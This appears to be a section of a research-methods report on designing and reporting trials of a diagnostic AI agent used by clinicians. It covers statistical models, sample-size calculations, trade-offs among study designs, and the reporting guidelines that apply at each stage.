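log-odds of a right answer = overall level + arm + clinician + case + (case × arm)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Modeling the log-odds keeps every predicted chance between 0 and 100%. The model treats the clinicians and the cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. The last term lets the agent help more on some cases than on others. Researchers can convert the arm effect into percentage points, which are easier to understand.

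Radiology has its own methods for the same problem, called multi-reader multi-case analysis. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe a widely used version, which models each reader's overall score instead of the single answers:

score = average + condition + reader + (reader × condition) + error

The "reader" term represents a reader's skill, and "reader × condition" represents how much more or less than average that reader gains from the new method. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The examples involve scans, but according to the FDA paper, researchers have also validated the approach for binary outcomes, such as right or wrong. The software handles studies in which each reader works under just one condition, as in the three-arm protocol, but it compares only two conditions at a time.

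### How many clinicians and cases?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In a paired comparison, every case has one answer from each condition. Only discordant cases, where one answer is right and the other wrong, help show which condition is better.

Suppose 30% of cases are discordant, and the agent's arm is 10 points more accurate. Then 20% of cases favour the agent and 10% go against it. With D for the discordant share and d for the difference, the number of cases needed is

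n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With D = 0.30 and d = 0.10, the study needs about 233 cases. It would need about 155 if 20% of cases were discordant, and about 312 if 40% were. A small pilot study is a good way to find out which discordance rate is realistic.

The figure of 233 assumes that the pairs of answers are independent, which would require each clinician to read only one record. If each clinician reads four records, multiplying by 1.6 is not enough. Pairing answers by case removes some of the variation in case difficulty, but not the differences in skill between the two clinicians who answer.

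If arm A gets 60% right and arm C gets 70%, the variances of single answers are 0.24 and 0.21, which add up to 0.45. Pairing subtracts 0.16, leaving 0.29. Clustering raises the 0.45 to 0.72, and subtracting the same 0.16 leaves 0.56. This is 1.93 times 0.29, so the study needs about 450 records instead of 233, or 113 clinicians in each arm.

Giving each clinician more records has a limited effect on how many clinicians the study needs. With 12 records each instead of four, it would still need 86 clinicians per arm. Even with an unlimited number of records, it would need more than 70.

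The locked first answers help more, because they measure how well each clinician diagnosed before the arms diverged. If adjusting for them removed 40% of the remaining variation, about 68 clinicians per arm would be enough. Nobody can know that percentage in advance, so the total at the start of this section is a range, from roughly 200 to 340.

The panel's specialists would need a great deal of time to diagnose 450 records. A quarter as many records, each read by four clinicians in every arm, would give the same number of answers. This would lose little precision if the agent helps about equally on all cases, but it could lose a lot if the benefit varies. In the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, the same model was nearly useless on one vignette and perfect on others.

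The effect of dialogue (C − B) is the hardest to measure. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many clinicians as detecting a 10-point difference, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 11 times as many. A study planned around a 10-point difference would estimate the effect to within about plus or minus 7 points. If it found a 3-point benefit, the true effect could be anywhere from a 10-point benefit to a 4-point harm.

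### Why one team is not enough

Adding cases to the HeartAgent study would have measured its one pair's benefit more precisely, but other pairs may benefit more or less.

Suppose the agent's true benefit differs between teams, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The uncertainty about the average team then has two sources:

variance = (variance between teams ÷ number of teams) + (variance between cases ÷ total number of cases read)

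With one team, the first part stays at 8² = 64 no matter how many cases the team reads. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated average benefit, assuming that the teams read different cases and that 30% of cases are discordant.

| Teams | Cases per team | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.0 points |
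| 10 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 points |

One team reading 1,000 cases and 20 teams reading 50 cases each do the same amount of work, but the 20 teams give an estimate more than three times as precise. A study with one team also can't measure how much teams differ. The 8 points in this example are an assumption that results from a single team could not confirm or correct.

Hillis and Schartz give an example based on a real study, in which five radiologists looked for aortic dissection in two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. From its results, they calculated that a new study would need 170 cases with six readers, or 213 with five, to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, an accuracy score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

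They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study whose conclusions are meant to apply to readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, which means the conclusions apply to new cases but only to those particular readers. They still consider such a study an important first step, which seems a fair description of the HeartAgent experiment.

### What cheaper designs give up

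The simplest way to make the study smaller is to drop an arm, which reduces the number of clinicians needed by a third. Without arm B, researchers can still measure the whole effect of iterative review, but they can't tell whether the conversation added anything to the agent's first reply. Dropping arm A is worse because it brings back the problem that ALLIANCE exposed.

A crossover study largely removes differences in skill between clinicians from the comparison, so five or six radiologists can be enough in the MRI example. However, clinicians may remember the cases or carry over what they learned from the agent. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes common precautions in radiology, where readers see the cases in random order and often wait at least a month before reading the same one again. A month may be too short for a written record with a memorable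 story. A crossover is better suited to testing whether the agent helps than to studying dialogue, because comparing all three arms would require each clinician to read every record three times.

In a stepped introduction, a hospital group gives the agent to its clinics one after another, in random order, until all have it. This involves real patients and costs little if the group was going to introduce the agent anyway. But more of the assisted visits happen late in the study, when staff have more experience and different illnesses may be going around. Researchers can correct for the date by comparing clinics that have the agent with those still waiting, but they need many clinics to do this well. The design also lacks locked first answers, so researchers can't separate the effect of the agent's advice from that of a second look. Agweyu and colleagues avoided the problem with dates by randomising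 clinical officers who worked in the same clinics over the same months.

The cheapest option is retrospective reading without a control group. Clinicians diagnose old records with the agent's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the diagnoses the treating doctors entered at the time. This halves recruitment but loses most of the other advantages of a controlled study. As on the Johannesburg wards, the treating doctors were busy and had no tidy file to work from, so they could score lower even if the agent contributed nothing. Retrospective reading can show whether the software works and how many cases are discordant, which researchers need to know before planning a randomised study.

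### Which reporting guidelines apply?

Reporting guidelines are checklists of the information a paper must include. The right one depends on the stage of the research, and several have changed recently.

A study in which the agent works alone on stored records is a test of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in the general reporting guideline for such tests.

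*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant checklist for studies in which clinicians use the agent. It names Goh's trial as an example of the research it covers. The guideline requires researchers to report the model's version, the last date of its training, the date they ran the model if it is closed, and the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test set. Readers can use these details to judge whether the model's training data might have included the test cases.

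In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and colleagues advise researchers running randomised trials to follow CONSORT, the standard guideline for such trials, as well as TRIPOD-LLM. This matters for the three-arm protocol because TRIPOD-LLM's items on registration and a published protocol apply only to studies in a healthcare setting. The current version of CONSORT, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a new open science section that covers registration, the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

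CONSORT-AI, the AI supplement to CONSORT, adds 14 items to the 2010 checklist, so its item numbers refer to that version (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). For now, researchers should use the 2025 checklist and add the AI items to it.

DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which an AI system affects the care of real patients, after tests on stored records and before large trials.

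| Stage | Guideline | What it asks about clinicians and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, stored records | STARD-AI | The intended user and the expertise required; whether the people setting the reference knew the AI's results |
| Clinicians with the agent, stored records | TRIPOD-LLM, plus CONSORT 2025 and CONSORT-AI if randomised | The level of human oversight; whether users must interact with the model, and with what expertise |
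| First small studies with patients | DECIDE-AI | Users' training; how often they used the system, agreed with it or changed their minds; their learning curves |
| Large randomised trials with patients | CONSORT 2025 plus CONSORT-AI | The version used; users' part in handling the input; how the output contributed to decisions; the AI's errors |

A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), also covers LLM studies.

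A paper can satisfy all of these and still describe a weak study. To judge the design, reviewers can use QUADAS-C, a tool for assessing bias when a study compares two or more diagnostic tests. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* notes that the tool also applies to comparisons of readers with and without AI. Reviewers use it to check whether the study used pairing or randomisation, and whether the people making one reading were unaware of the other. In the three-arm protocol, clinicians remember their first answers during the second look, but the comparison between arms is still fair because this is true of all three.

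The checklists barely cover conversation. CONSORT-AI predates chatbots of this kind, and its item on human–AI interaction concerns the input, such as an endoscopist choosing which video clips the software should examine. STARD-AI comes closest because it includes an item on whether the AI's outputs are stored and can be audited. None of the AI guidelines in the table covers reporting the number of turns, the full transcript or who first named the correct diagnosis, so researchers who study iterative review will have to report these on their own initiative.
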